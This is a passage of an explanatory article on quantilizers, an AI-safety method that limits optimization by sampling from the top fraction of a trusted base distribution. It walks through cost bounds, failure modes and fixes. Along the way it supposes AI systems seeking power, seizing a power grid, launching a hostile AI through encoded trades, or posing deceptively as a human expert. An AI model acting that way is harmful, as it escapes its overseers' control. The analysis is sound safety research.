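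To get the highest average score within these caps, a rule must give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. If a rule gives probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, moving some of that probability to the better action raises the average. Filling the caps in this order uses exactly the top fraction *q* of γ, which gives the *q*-quantilizer.

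For the school with *q* = 0.2, the caps are 10% for the data sale, 40% for the auction and 100% for the letters to businesses. Suppose a more cautious rule gives these plans 5%, 40% and 55%. Moving 5 percentage points from the letters to the data sale raises the average proxy score by $2,350, which counts as an improvement under the theorem. The quantilizer maximizes that average within the caps, so it gives a harmful plan that scores well as much probability as its cap allows.

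The theorem is also why a quantilizer has to choose at random. A rule that always takes the same action gives it a probability of 1, which satisfies the bound only if γ already gives that action a probability of at least *q*. Carey points out that this counts against a common way of combining imitation with optimization, in which a system adds a score for resembling people to its score on the proxy, then takes the action with the highest total. The 1,000 equally likely plans all get the same imitation score, so the system would take the top-ranked one and incur the full 10,000. When the actions form a continuum, such as the angles of a steering wheel, any exact action has a probability of zero, so a rule that always takes the same one has no guarantee.

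A commenter on *Explained Simply* proposed sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of the 90th and 100th. This skips the very top, where the strangest plans are likely to be. It still keeps a tenth of γ, so it has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, but it scores lower on the proxy. It would avoid the costly plan in the 1,000-plan example. If that plan ranked 120th, however, this method could select it, while the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer would discard it. Skipping the top makes sense if designers have good reason to think the harm is concentrated there.

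Taylor's theorem is for designers who know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. Another commenter on *Explained Simply* considers the theorem the important part of her work for this reason. People may well know of a safe policy but be unable to say anything useful about the costs of departing from it.

### A second derivation, from Goodhart's law

In January 2016 Taylor reached the same rule from a different starting point. Let V(*a*) be the true value of an action *a*, which the designers can't calculate. They know only that the average size of the gap between the proxy EU(*a*) and V(*a*), over actions drawn from γ, is at most some number *k*. They don't know which actions have the large errors.

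We can find what an agent can guarantee by imagining an adversary who sees the agent's rule and then places the errors where they will do the most damage, while keeping their average within the limit set by *k*. This adversary is only a device for finding the worst case, unlike the manipulating agents in adversarial Goodhart, which are real.

The adversary would gain nothing by making an action better than its score, so every error it places is an overestimate. The error EU(*a*) − V(*a*) is then never negative, and it plays the part of the cost function. The most damaging place for it is the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to γ. If that action is *b*, the adversary can give it an error of *k*/γ(*b*), which uses up the whole allowance. The agent takes *b* with probability R(*b*), so it loses *k* × R(*b*)/γ(*b*) on average. The true value that it can guarantee is

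E_R[EU] − *k* × (the largest value of R(*a*)/γ(*a*))

A *q*-quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q*, whereas a maximizer whose chosen action had a probability of one in a million under γ could lose a million times *k*. By the optimality theorem, no other rule with the same largest ratio of an action's probability under the rule to its probability under γ has a higher expected proxy utility. The agent with the best guarantee is therefore a quantilizer for some value of *q*, which guarantees a true value of at least E_Q[EU] − *k*/*q*.

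With this version, designers who know *k* can calculate which *q* gives the best guarantee. Suppose that the school's proxy is off by at most $1,200 on average over the plans that its staff would choose. The guarantee is $1,300 with *q* = 1 and $2,000 with *q* = 0.5. It peaks at about $2,670 with *q* = 0.3, then falls to $2,500 with *q* = 0.2. With *q* = 0.02, the system always sells the data, and the guarantee is a loss of $10,000. In the worst case, the sale does $60,000 of harm, which averages $1,200 over the staff's plans because they would sell the data only 2% of the time.

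Taylor also allows the agent to do nothing, which has a value of zero, so it should act only if the best quantilizer's guarantee is above zero. Acting half the time would only halve the guarantee, so the agent should either always act or never act. No quantilizer can guarantee a positive result if *k* is at least as large as the average proxy utility under γ, with negative scores counted as zero. None of the school's fundraising plans has a negative score and the average is $2,500, so with an average error of $3,000 the system should do nothing.

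Estimating *k* is harder than using it, because rare, large errors can easily be absent from past results. If the school looked back over 20 fundraisers that its staff had chosen in this way, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none was a data sale, in which case the records would not show the $60,000 error.

### When the proxy leaves out benefits

The cost bound limits harm but does not guarantee a good result. People's ordinary actions may have good effects that the proxy omits, and a quantilizer can lose these effects by discarding the actions that produce them. This doesn't matter in Taylor's second derivation, because *k* includes errors in both directions and a hidden benefit can't cancel out a hidden harm.

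Carey examined a weaker condition, in which the two can cancel. He supposes that γ is the distribution of people's demonstrations of a task, and that the hidden effects of these demonstrations are, on average, no worse than a loss of *k*. The idea is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations.

If hidden effects are never positive, Carey's guarantee is the same as Taylor's. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to *b*, the guaranteed true value falls to

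E_Q[EU] − *k*/*q* − *b* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

The extra term accounts for the possibility that benefits among the discarded actions were offsetting larger harms among those the quantilizer keeps. For the school with *k* = $1,200 and *q* = 0.2, allowing for hidden benefits of up to $500 reduces the guarantee from $2,500 to $500.

A quantilizer loses its advantage if hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms are limited. If it discards any action, an adversary can assign that action an enormous benefit and every other action the maximum harm while keeping the average over γ acceptable. The quantilizer then causes as much hidden harm as a maximizer and scores lower. Carey shows that either the maximizer or plain imitation has the best guarantee in this case, depending on the numbers.

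If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial an action can be, only exact imitation of people has any guarantee. Any other rule takes some action more often than people do and another less often, and an adversary can make the first hugely harmful and the second hugely beneficial.

For a task with a narrow purpose, it may be reasonable to assume that the proxy mostly errs by overlooking harms. This assumption is much less reasonable for an AI that acts freely in the world, since an ordinary action can have large consequences, both good and bad.

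### Whether the cost is acceptable

All of these guarantees are relative to γ, so they don't show that the quantilizer's expected cost is acceptable. If people's ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a 0.01-quantilizer may have a chance as high as one in 10,000. Designers therefore need a base distribution that is 1/*q* times safer than they would otherwise require. The bound applies to the average cost, so a quantilizer that satisfies it can still pick the worst plan available. It also covers only a single decision, and the protection weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row.

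The same factor limits how useful a quantilizer can be. Suppose the only good cure for a disease is a plan that γ would produce once in a million draws. For a quantilizer to have an even chance of picking it, *q* must be two in a million or less, and the bound then permits up to 500,000 times the cost of γ. MIRI's announcement mentions a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, meant to soften this trade-off. It requires low impact only within some restricted domain, in the hope of getting more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost.

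Demski and Garrabrant find the approach attractive because designers can trust a class of actions without having to trust any particular action in it. The bound holds even if nobody knows which of the 1,000 plans is the harmful one. But they also call the approach risky, because performance seems to improve as designers adjust *q*, while the risk rises unnoticed until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

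This could happen with the 1,000 plans. A designer who tries *q* = 0.1 twenty times has about an 82% chance of never seeing the disastrous plan. The results are good, so the designer tries 0.01. The results improve, but each choice now has a 10% chance of disaster. At 0.001 the system picks the disastrous plan every time. The proxy score rises at every step, so the designer can't use it to tell when to stop. The only protection is to set *q* in advance, based on an estimate of how much harm an action drawn from γ would do.

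## The choice of base distribution

The cost bound only limits a quantilizer's expected cost relative to γ's, so γ itself has to be safe. According to Taylor and colleagues, the main problem with quantilizers is finding a base distribution from which a random action is safe, yet a random action from the top 1% will probably solve the task.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A γ that always does nothing is safe, and a γ made of a superintelligent maximizer's favourite plans would solve the task. To see how the conditions conflict, suppose γ produces a solution with probability *s* and a disaster with probability *d*. Suppose also that the disasters score highest on the proxy, the solutions come next and everything else scores lower. A quantilizer with *q* = *s* + *d* keeps only solutions and disasters, and it picks a disaster with probability *d*/(*s* + *d*):

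| Solutions under γ | Disasters under γ | Chance that the quantilizer picks a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 999 in 1,000 |

Changing *q* does not improve these odds. With *q* ten times as large, the quantilizer picks both disasters and solutions a tenth as often. With a smaller *q*, it discards solutions before it discards disasters. If the disasters scored below the solutions, a small *q* would remove them, but Goodhart's law is a reason not to count on that. The important property of a proposed γ is therefore how much more often it produces solutions than disasters.

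### People as the base distribution

Taylor's standard example of γ weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. Ordinary human behaviour has a long record, so designers have at least a rough idea of how often it ends badly. This γ also gives little weight to the plans that worry safety researchers most, such as MIRI's example of seizing control of resources.

The approach works well when people can already do the task some of the time. Suppose people steer a robot with a joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time. If the proxy scores attempts that produce good coffee above those that don't, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts should succeed nearly every time. Its expected harm is at most four times theirs, which is tolerable if the worst they usually do is break a cup.

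Human behaviour is not always harmless, since people also commit fraud and start wars. Designers could restrict γ to what a good person would do, for example by asking a model of human writing to continue a text about a good person attempting the task. But that description also fits someone who only thinks he is good. Quantilizers can fairly be defended as an alternative to outright optimization for cases where γ is already safe and light filtering is enough, rather than as a way to make an unsafe γ safe.

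It is also unclear what the probability of a human action means. A very accurate model of a person deciding whether to wear a jacket might predict the choice with near certainty. γ would then contain a single action, and the quantilizer would return it for any *q*. A less accurate model would spread probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the model's inaccuracy more than the person's real alternatives.

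One suggested answer is that people often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, rather than because they rejected it. Designers could vary the starting conditions and collect the different decisions that result. The model might predict what the person would do in a slightly colder room, with the options in another order, or just after thinking of a random word. This could work in many cases, but it can also make decisions worse. A person who feels colder will choose the jacket more often, even if the real weather doesn't call for it. The designers would also choose which variations to include, so γ would partly reflect their own choices.

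Another suggestion is to define the base distribution without reference to human behavior, using an impact measure to give high-impact actions low probability. This requires a good impact measure, which was an open problem in the 2016 agenda.

### Errors in a learned copy

Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, so designers would have to train a model to imitate people and use the model as γ. The cost bound then holds relative to the model. If the model overestimates the probability that a person would take a terrible action, the quantilizer may multiply that inflated probability by 1/*q*.

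Suppose people would take some disastrous action once in a billion decisions, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000. The model would still look like an excellent imitator, since there is about a 90% chance that the disastrous action wouldn't appear in 1,000 samples. A 0.01-quantilizer would take that action at most once in ten million decisions if it used a perfect model of people, but might take it once in a hundred using this one.

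*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, weights each by how well it fits the data, and averages their predictions. In familiar situations, the data have already reduced the weight of the bad hypotheses, but a hypothesis that fits all past behaviour may still be badly wrong about what the demonstrator would do in an unprecedented situation. If its weight is one in 10,000, it can raise the probability of an action the demonstrator would never take by as much as one in 10,000.

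The optimizer in that paper is a reinforcement learner, not a quantilizer. It has a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A quantilizer's limit is stricter because it caps the ratio for every action. But both limits start from the imitator, so neither corrects an imitator that imitates people inaccurately.

One remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. It uses only those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

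For the school that wants to raise money, suppose three hypotheses about the staff are serious:

| Plan | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to local businesses | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Run a raffle | 40% | 49% | 10% | 10% |
| Sell families' personal data | 0% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask the staff | | | | 40% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give the data sale some probability because hypotheses B and C do, but the pessimistic imitator gives it none. If any of the serious hypotheses is correct, the pessimistic imitator never makes a plan more likely than the staff would. A quantilizer that caps each plan's probability at 1/*q* times the pessimistic imitator's probability therefore keeps its guarantee relative to the real staff, not just a model of them.

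The guarantee depends on the correct hypothesis being among the serious ones. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the correct hypothesis's initial weight. The designers have to estimate that weight because they don't know which hypothesis is correct. A smaller α is safer, but it includes more hypotheses that can disagree, which leads to more requests for help.

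*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes this imitator as intractable, meaning no realistic computer could run it exactly. The pessimistic probabilities also add to less than 1, so there may be no ordinary policy close to them. An optimizer built on top must therefore be able to refuse to act, and ideally it would ask a person whenever it refuses. The paper concedes that continuing to need human oversight may be a significant drawback. This would matter most on unprecedented tasks, where the hypotheses differ most and people are least likely to know the answer.

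### Why a uniform distribution fails

Designers could avoid modelling people by giving every action the same probability, but useful actions would then be very rare. The coffee robot would nearly always twitch on the floor if it received random motor commands. Making coffee would require an extremely small *q*, and the bound on expected harm would then be a very large multiple of the base distribution's expected harm.

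A uniform γ also contains no information about which actions are normal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that quantilizers over a uniform distribution still tend to favour power-seeking outcomes. They use "seeking power" to mean moving to situations from which many different outcomes remain possible. Staying alive is the simplest example, because a dead agent has no options left.

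The video game Pac-Man illustrates the idea. Suppose the game can end with Pac-Man dying at once, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. With a uniform γ and *q* = 0.5, a quantilizer picks the best outcome with probability two-thirds and the second best with probability one-third. Immediate death has the highest utility in two of the six assignments, so the quantilizer favours death in those two and survival in the other four.

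The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains *n* copies of it. For any assignment of utilities to outcomes, at least *n* times as many rearrangements of those utilities make the quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. If staying alive leads to 500 times as many outcomes as dying, at least 500 times as many rearrangements make it favour staying alive as make it favour dying. Turner and Tadepalli proved the same for maximizers, satisficers and even agents that minimize their utility.

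Some critics cite these results to argue that quantilization is a dead end, since an agent can pursue a goal much too far even if it stops short of the extreme.

Turner and Tadepalli's result is a serious objection to a uniform γ, but they only conjecture that it extends to other base distributions. When one outcome involves dying and 999 involve surviving, a uniform γ gives survival a probability of 99.9% before any optimization. Much of the tendency toward survival therefore comes from counting every outcome equally. If people would seize a power grid once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer over their actions would do so at most once in ten million, however many options the grid would open up. For a human γ, the danger depends on how rare such actions are and how small *q* has to be.

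### Solutions that people almost never find

Hard tasks need a very small *q*, because an action with probability *p* under the base distribution γ has a probability of at most *p*/*q* of being chosen. If *q* is small enough for the quantilizer to find a solution that people would produce once in a billion attempts, a disaster that they would cause equally rarely can become just as likely as the solution. Designers can't confine the system to things that people commonly do if the task requires something that people almost never do.

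Suppose γ is built from a generative model, a system that learns to produce text like the human text in its training data. If designers ask the model what a good person would do about an unsolved problem in quantum chemistry, then with *q* = 1 they get a single attempt by a fairly ordinary person. That attempt is very unlikely to end in world takeover, but also very unlikely to solve the problem.

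The base distribution could instead be modeled on an exceptionally able scientist. This would raise the quality of the answers to the top of the human range, but it would also increase some of the risks. An able biologist might invent a valuable technology that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic, although human biologists already pose that risk without AI.

To get more impressive proposals, the designers would have to draw many samples and keep the best. The model might then write as a biologist more capable than any likely to exist, or as a living biologist doing the best work of their career. It might also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. All of these are rare under γ, and all might produce very impressive proposals, so scoring proposals on impressiveness would not distinguish them.

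Designers would also have great difficulty checking γ for events this rare. To be 95% confident that disasters occur less than once in a billion draws, they would need to inspect about three billion draws without finding one, and they would have to be able to recognize every disaster they saw. Testing can't establish much about behaviour that nobody has ever observed, though it can show that a joystick operator rarely wrecks the kitchen.

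Demski and Garrabrant also ask where trusted distributions come from. If the true average error under γ is ten times what designers estimated when they set *q*, they will run ten times the risk they meant to accept. They won't be able to tell from rising proxy scores that the system is about to fail.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes to reach unusual abilities in stages. People supply an initial safe distribution over question-answering systems and a way to judge them. Quantilizing gives a new distribution over systems, which then supply the safe distribution and the way to judge for the next stage. The process repeats until another stage would change nothing. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power because it is meant to specify an ideal.

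If each stage keeps 10%, it can multiply the probability of a bad system by 10, so after nine stages the bound relative to the original distribution is a factor of a billion, the same as for keeping one in a billion in a single stage. Staging helps only if the intermediate judges are good enough to remove dangers that the first judge would have missed. Even if a gradual path from average to superhuman ability never switched suddenly from human-like systems to alien ones, it could still lead gradually from an average person to a very dangerous model.

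### How many bits of choice

One critic on LessWrong argued that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/*q*) bits. By this measure, a *q* of one in a thousand allows about 10 bits, one in a million about 20, and one in a billion about 30.

Suppose the best strategy that *n* bits can describe makes up about one in 2ⁿ of all random strategies. A quantilizer with *q* near 1/2ⁿ will then do at least as well as an optimizer limited to *n*-bit strategies. Conversely, a computer program can generate a long, fixed list of random strategies. Roughly the first 2ⁿ entries will probably include one from the top 1/2ⁿ, and an optimizer can specify it with about *n* bits. The two agents therefore perform about equally well, give or take a constant number of bits.

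The critic concluded that quantilizers had failed. MIRI had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and was generally not satisfied with that approach.

Other commenters objected that the argument depends on the base distribution. The critic replied that the argument assumes only that about one in 2ⁿ random strategies carries out any given *n*-bit strategy. This assumption is plausible when γ consists of random computer programs or random movements, but false for a human γ. A short program that takes over a computer network may need few bits to write down, but people might almost never write it.

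The comparison is more favourable to quantilizers when γ is human. One commenter observed that a 0.25-quantilizer over joystick operators is like an imitation of a human operator plus a superintelligence that may contribute two bits to select among the things the human might do. The commenter noted that the two designs could still work differently internally, and so differ in how likely the system is to attack its own hardware.

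Designers could draw 1,024 fresh plans from γ and let a superintelligent system choose one, which takes 10 bits. No plan could become more than 1,024 times as likely as it is under γ, because the system can choose only from the plans drawn. This gives the same kind of cost bound as a quantilizer. If the list of plans were fixed in advance, the system would pick the same plan every time and the bound would no longer hold.

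Counting bits is therefore a good way to measure how much selection a quantilizer applies, but it gives little reason to think that all such selection is equally dangerous. Using ten bits to choose among 1,024 human fundraising plans will probably do little harm. Thirty bits are enough to pick one plan out of a billion, and with that much selection it matters a great deal what the strangest plans are.

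### Butterfly effects

Even a perfect copy of human behaviour might fail to give a useful guarantee. In her 2015 forum post, Taylor worried that most ordinary actions might have very good or very bad results because of butterfly effects, in which a small event sets off a long chain of consequences. People can't tell in advance which actions will have which effects, so the good and the bad roughly cancel out. The cost bound doesn't reflect this cancellation, because a cost can't be negative.

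Suppose that every plan the school's staff might choose eventually does either $1 million of good or $1 million of harm, with equal probability. The hidden effects average to zero, but the expected cost under γ, which counts only the harm, is $500,000. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the bound is therefore $5 million. This bound is true but rules nothing out, because none of these plans can do more than $1 million of harm.

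The quantilizer won't necessarily do harm. If the proxy is unrelated to the hidden effects, the top tenth of the plans will contain the same mixture as the rest, and the effects will still average zero. But if high proxy scores go with harmful effects, the quantilizer will do harm on average. For example, if the harmful half of the plans scores above the beneficial half, a 0.5-quantilizer will choose only harmful plans and do $1 million of damage every time.

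Taylor suggested that a superintelligence might be able to predict which ordinary actions will turn out well and which badly. Its estimates of proxy utility would then include distant consequences that no person could foresee. If asked to raise money for the school, it might choose a particular letter to a particular business because it predicts that the letter will eventually close a rival school and bring in that school's donors. The letter would still be ordinary under γ. Human actions are safe partly because people can't select them for effects like these, and a quantilizer that copies those actions doesn't share that limitation.

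How serious this is depends on how predictable such chains are, which Taylor left open. She wondered whether "false thermodynamic miracles", a trick in which an agent plans as though some very improbable physical event will happen, could interfere with butterfly effects. MIRI's summary of her full paper lists the problem among the known weaknesses, noting that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

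The approach therefore looks most reasonable for tasks with short-lived, local effects, such as making coffee, and much less so for running a company or a research programme.

### Attempts at repair

One proposed fix is Taylor's "targeted-impact" variant, which requires the quantilizer to have low impact only within a chosen domain. For example, a trading system might have to avoid affecting market stability but be free to optimize hard when researching companies.

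This may not make small values of *q* any less risky. One reader worked through the derivation and found that it ended in exactly the same condition as ordinary quantilization, and so apparently in the same algorithm. He asked where the improvement came from.

The aim is also a problem. The ordinary cost bound covers every harm, including those the designers never thought of, but protection that applies only within a chosen domain requires them to know where harm will occur. A trading system that must not disturb the market could still bribe officials or break into a competitor's computers. Quantilizers were supposed to tolerate designers leaving something important off a list.

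A simpler repair is to exclude the very highest-ranked actions. Taylor's theorem gives no reason to do this, but it can be the best policy if the proxy becomes rapidly less accurate as scores rise. If designers knew the exact distribution of the proxy's errors, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there instead of choosing at random. However, small mistakes about that distribution can greatly change the answer.

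Suppose one in 10,000 draws from γ is a solution and one in a million is a disaster, with all the disasters at the top. Skipping the top one in 100,000 removes every disaster and less than a tenth of the solutions, which would work well for a robot that stacks blocks. But if only one draw in a billion is a solution, the cut may well remove the solutions too. Cutting off the top works best on tasks where people already find plenty of good solutions. Ordinary quantilizers are also least risky on those tasks.

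Taylor and colleagues saw more promise in the adversarial reasoning behind quantilizers than in any particular cutoff. They suggested that suitable assumptions about an adversary might make mild optimization part of a system's goal. One version would limit the adversary to cost functions that a machine could learn, instead of allowing any cost function. A second system would bet on whether each action came from the AI or from γ, and the AI would have to score well without letting it win. Engineers could train the two together, and the AI could search for good actions without drawing a billion samples. This would protect only against differences that the second system can learn to detect, so it could miss a subtle disaster.

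Designers can also change the task. If they want one paperclip, they can cap the utility at one paperclip and give the AI only some steel, basic machinery to melt and stretch it, and a pair of robot arms. They can then be fairly confident that a safe plan exists, because they can see how they would make the paperclip themselves. There are probably many similar safe plans, so γ should contain many solutions and *q* can stay large. This approach depends on people being able to predict that a safe plan exists, and nobody yet knows what equipment to provide for a task like finding a cure for cancer.

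## Why the guarantee weakens over repeated decisions

The cost bound covers only one decision. A trading system or a household robot makes thousands, and a quantilizer that applies its rule separately to each one can do far more than 1/*q* times the harm that the base distribution γ would do. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

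### Two games

Taylor showed the problem in her 2015 forum post with two unrelated games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. Under γ, all numbers are equally likely, and *q* is 12.5%.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it names a number above 0.875 both times. It could instead treat the pair of numbers as a single action, rank the pairs by their sum and keep the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

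On a square that represents all possible pairs, joint quantilization keeps a triangle in the top corner with an eighth of the area. Separate quantilization keeps a small square in the same corner with only a sixty-fourth of the area. The worst case for both methods is that all the harm lies inside that small square:

| Method | Pairs kept | Average total score | Worst-case cost relative to γ |
|---|---|---|---|
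| Draw from γ | All | 1 | 1 |
| Joint, *q* = 1/8 | Sum of at least 1.5 | 1.67 | 8 |
| Separate, *q* = 1/8 in each game | Both above 0.875 | 1.875 | 64 |
| Joint, *q* = 1/64 | Sum of at least 1.82 | 1.88 | 64 |

Separate quantilization scores higher than joint quantilization with the same *q* because it optimizes harder. A joint quantilizer with *q* = 1/64 has the same worst case as separate quantilization but scores slightly higher, as the optimality theorem implies.

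Over *T* decisions, separate quantilization can make a sequence of actions up to (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely as it is under γ, because the factors for the individual decisions multiply. This also holds when later choices depend on earlier events, since the world responds to a given action with the same probabilities whoever takes it. Designers who want to limit the total factor must therefore raise *q* as the number of decisions grows:

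| Decisions | Total factor if *q* = 0.1 each time | *q* needed to keep the total factor at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.995 |

If it makes 1,000 decisions, the system can discard only about the worst 0.5% of its options each time, so it behaves almost like a plain imitator.

### Costs that add up

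The multiplied bound is very pessimistic for many tasks, because it allows for harm that occurs only when a whole series of choices goes a particular way. Suppose instead that each choice does its own harm and the total is the sum. For two independent decisions with costs *c*(*a*₁) and *c*(*a*₂), the single-decision bound applies to each term:

E_Q[*c*(*a*₁) + *c*(*a*₂)] ≤ E_γ[*c*(*a*₁)] / *q* + E_γ[*c*(*a*₂)] / *q* = E_γ[*c*(*a*₁) + *c*(*a*₂)] / *q*

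The factor is still 1/*q*, however many decisions there are. If people break two cups on average while making 1,000 separate cups of coffee, a 0.1-quantilizer doing the same work will break at most 20 on average.

Taylor warned that this assumption can be dangerous. Her counterexample is a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, where γ gives each option a probability of 50%. An unrelated computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades happen to match the source code of a hostile AI, the computer will start it.

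Each trade has a probability of one half under γ, so even an agent that deliberately wrote the program would make each trade at most twice as likely as γ does. Under the additive assumption, the agent could be at most twice as costly as γ. But the probability that γ would produce that particular sequence of a million trades is about 1 in 10^301,030.

Taylor did not expect an agent that quantilizes each trade separately to write the program, because in her setting it judges each trade by that trade's profit. Her point was that an agent that did write it would be acceptable under the additive assumption. The setting matters because a 0.5-quantilizer with two equally likely options always takes the better one, just as a maximizer would. If its proxy measured profit over many years, and it predicted that the hostile AI would increase that profit, it would choose the required trade every minute.

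She thought separate quantilization was usually harmless, and asked whether some condition on costs could permit it while ruling out the trading program. Such a condition would have to be weaker than additivity but still exclude some possible costs.

### Choosing a whole policy once

Designers can avoid the problem by having the system quantilize only once, over complete policies. The system ranks policies by their expected performance over its whole period of operation, draws one from the top fraction *q* and follows it. A policy can include responses to events, so the system doesn't have to follow a fixed sequence of actions. The original bound then covers all harm, including harm from combinations of actions. The quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also picks a policy at random and keeps to it, which gives a bound on its true reward in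 the long run.

The drawback is that this permits little optimization. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 trades, earning $1 for each correct choice and losing $1 for each wrong one, and can tell which choice is correct. Choices drawn from γ are again random, so they earn nothing on average. A 0.5-quantilizer that decides each trade separately earns the full $10,000, but its worst-case cost factor is 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A joint 0.01-quantilizer has a cost factor of 100, but it samples from the top 1% of random trade sequences, which earn about $267 on average.

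Designers also need a trusted distribution over policies. A bank may have records of millions of trades but only a few hundred traders' careers. It could train a model to imitate individual trades and multiply the probabilities, but then the errors multiply too. If the model overestimates the probability of each action in a harmful 1,000-action sequence by 1%, it overestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about 21,000.

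The system must also keep to the policy it chose. If it drew a new policy from the top 1% every morning, the bound would grow by a factor of 100 every day. In principle, the system could choose actions one at a time without this problem. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* treats a quantilizer as the worst-case planner in Taylor's derivation from Goodhart's law, and proves that such an agent can update after each event so that its later choices remain the best ones by its original standard. But the update depends on what its policy would have done if events had gone differently.

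This is because the agent optimizes its worst-case average over all the ways events could go. It can largely ignore a possible version of the true utility function in its present circumstances if that version would do well in most others, but it has to protect that version now if it would do badly elsewhere. A practical system would have to choose its next few actions without working out a complete policy for every alternative history, and the essay gives no efficient way of doing this.

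One commenter on LessWrong hoped to split the distribution over policies into smaller parts that a system could sample separately. Another doubted that such exact splits are common. The first commenter suggested using an approximate split to propose policies and then rejecting some of them to correct the probabilities, but had not yet worked out how much error the guarantee could tolerate.

### Limiting the time spent in each state

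Having harm add up across decisions is not enough to restore the 1/*q* factor if one decision affects the situation in which the system makes the next. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, turning left or right at each, and ends up in one of 1,024 rooms. People turn each way equally often, so they reach any given room once in 1,024 runs on average. A robot that applies a 0.5-quantilizer at every junction, ranking turns by where they lead, is at most twice as likely as people to make any given turn, but it reaches the highest-scoring room every time. If the hidden harm occurs in that room and each visit adds to the total, the robot causes 1,024 times as much harm as people do.

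Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) and the essay that preceded it dealt with this by limiting how often the agent ends up in each situation. She used a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. The world is in one of a set of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. The designers trust a reference policy σ, and they know only that its average penalty is at most some limit.

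Write Z_π(*s*) for the share of time that a policy π spends in state *s*, with later moments counting for less. The average reward that π can guarantee after penalties is then:

(average reward under π) − η × (the largest value of Z_π(*s*) / Z_σ(*s*))

η sets how heavily penalties count. It can represent the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true utility under σ. The formula has the same form as the one Taylor derives from Goodhart's law, except that time spent in states replaces the probabilities of actions. Always going to one room gives the robot a ratio of 1,024, so it beats imitating people only if it raises the average reward by more than 1,023 times η.

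Running the system for longer doesn't by itself weaken this guarantee. If people spend 0.1% of their time in some state and the system spends 1% of its time there, the system's average penalty from that state is ten times as high as theirs, however long it runs.

Kosoy calls a policy with the best guarantee "quantilal". If later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state. This policy may have to choose actions at random, which ordinary maximization in these models never requires. It generally isn't a draw from the top fraction of anything, because the agent can't divide its time among states freely. For example, it can't spend time in a room without also spending time in the corridors that lead there.

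Kosoy also proved that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the model. The method uses linear programming to find the largest possible guarantee under a set of linear constraints. The unknowns are the guarantee and the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make these shares add up to 1, keep them consistent with how the world moves between states, and exclude any state that σ never visits. For each remaining state, another constraint keeps the guarantee no higher than what the agent would get if the entire penalty fell on that state. In the resulting policy, the probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of time there divided by the total for that state.

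These results assume that the model is finite, that the agent knows how it works and can observe its states, and that harm depends on one state at a time. The model can represent the trading program if each state includes the full record of trades, but a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, so even an algorithm that is efficient relative to the number of states is no use. If the states leave out the record, no penalty can represent the harm. Kosoy planned to extend the work to unknown environments, partial observations and continuous states.

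In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) develop a related method for larger systems. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They penalize the trained policy for visiting different states and actions, using a neural network to estimate the difference. If the penalty is large enough, their theory gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

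Their penalty is the chi-squared divergence. For each state, it takes the ratio of the share of time the policy spends there to the share the base policy spends there. It then averages the squares of these ratios, weighted by the base policy's time in each state, and subtracts 1. This is more lenient than Kosoy's limit on the largest ratio. Suppose the base policy spends a millionth of its time in a state, and another policy visits that state 1,000 times as often. The state adds only about 1 to the chi-squared penalty, but Kosoy's ratio would be 1,000. The method therefore relies more on the proxy and the true reward being well correlated, and a correlation estimated from ordinary behaviour may provide little information about such a rare state.

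### Agents that run for a long time

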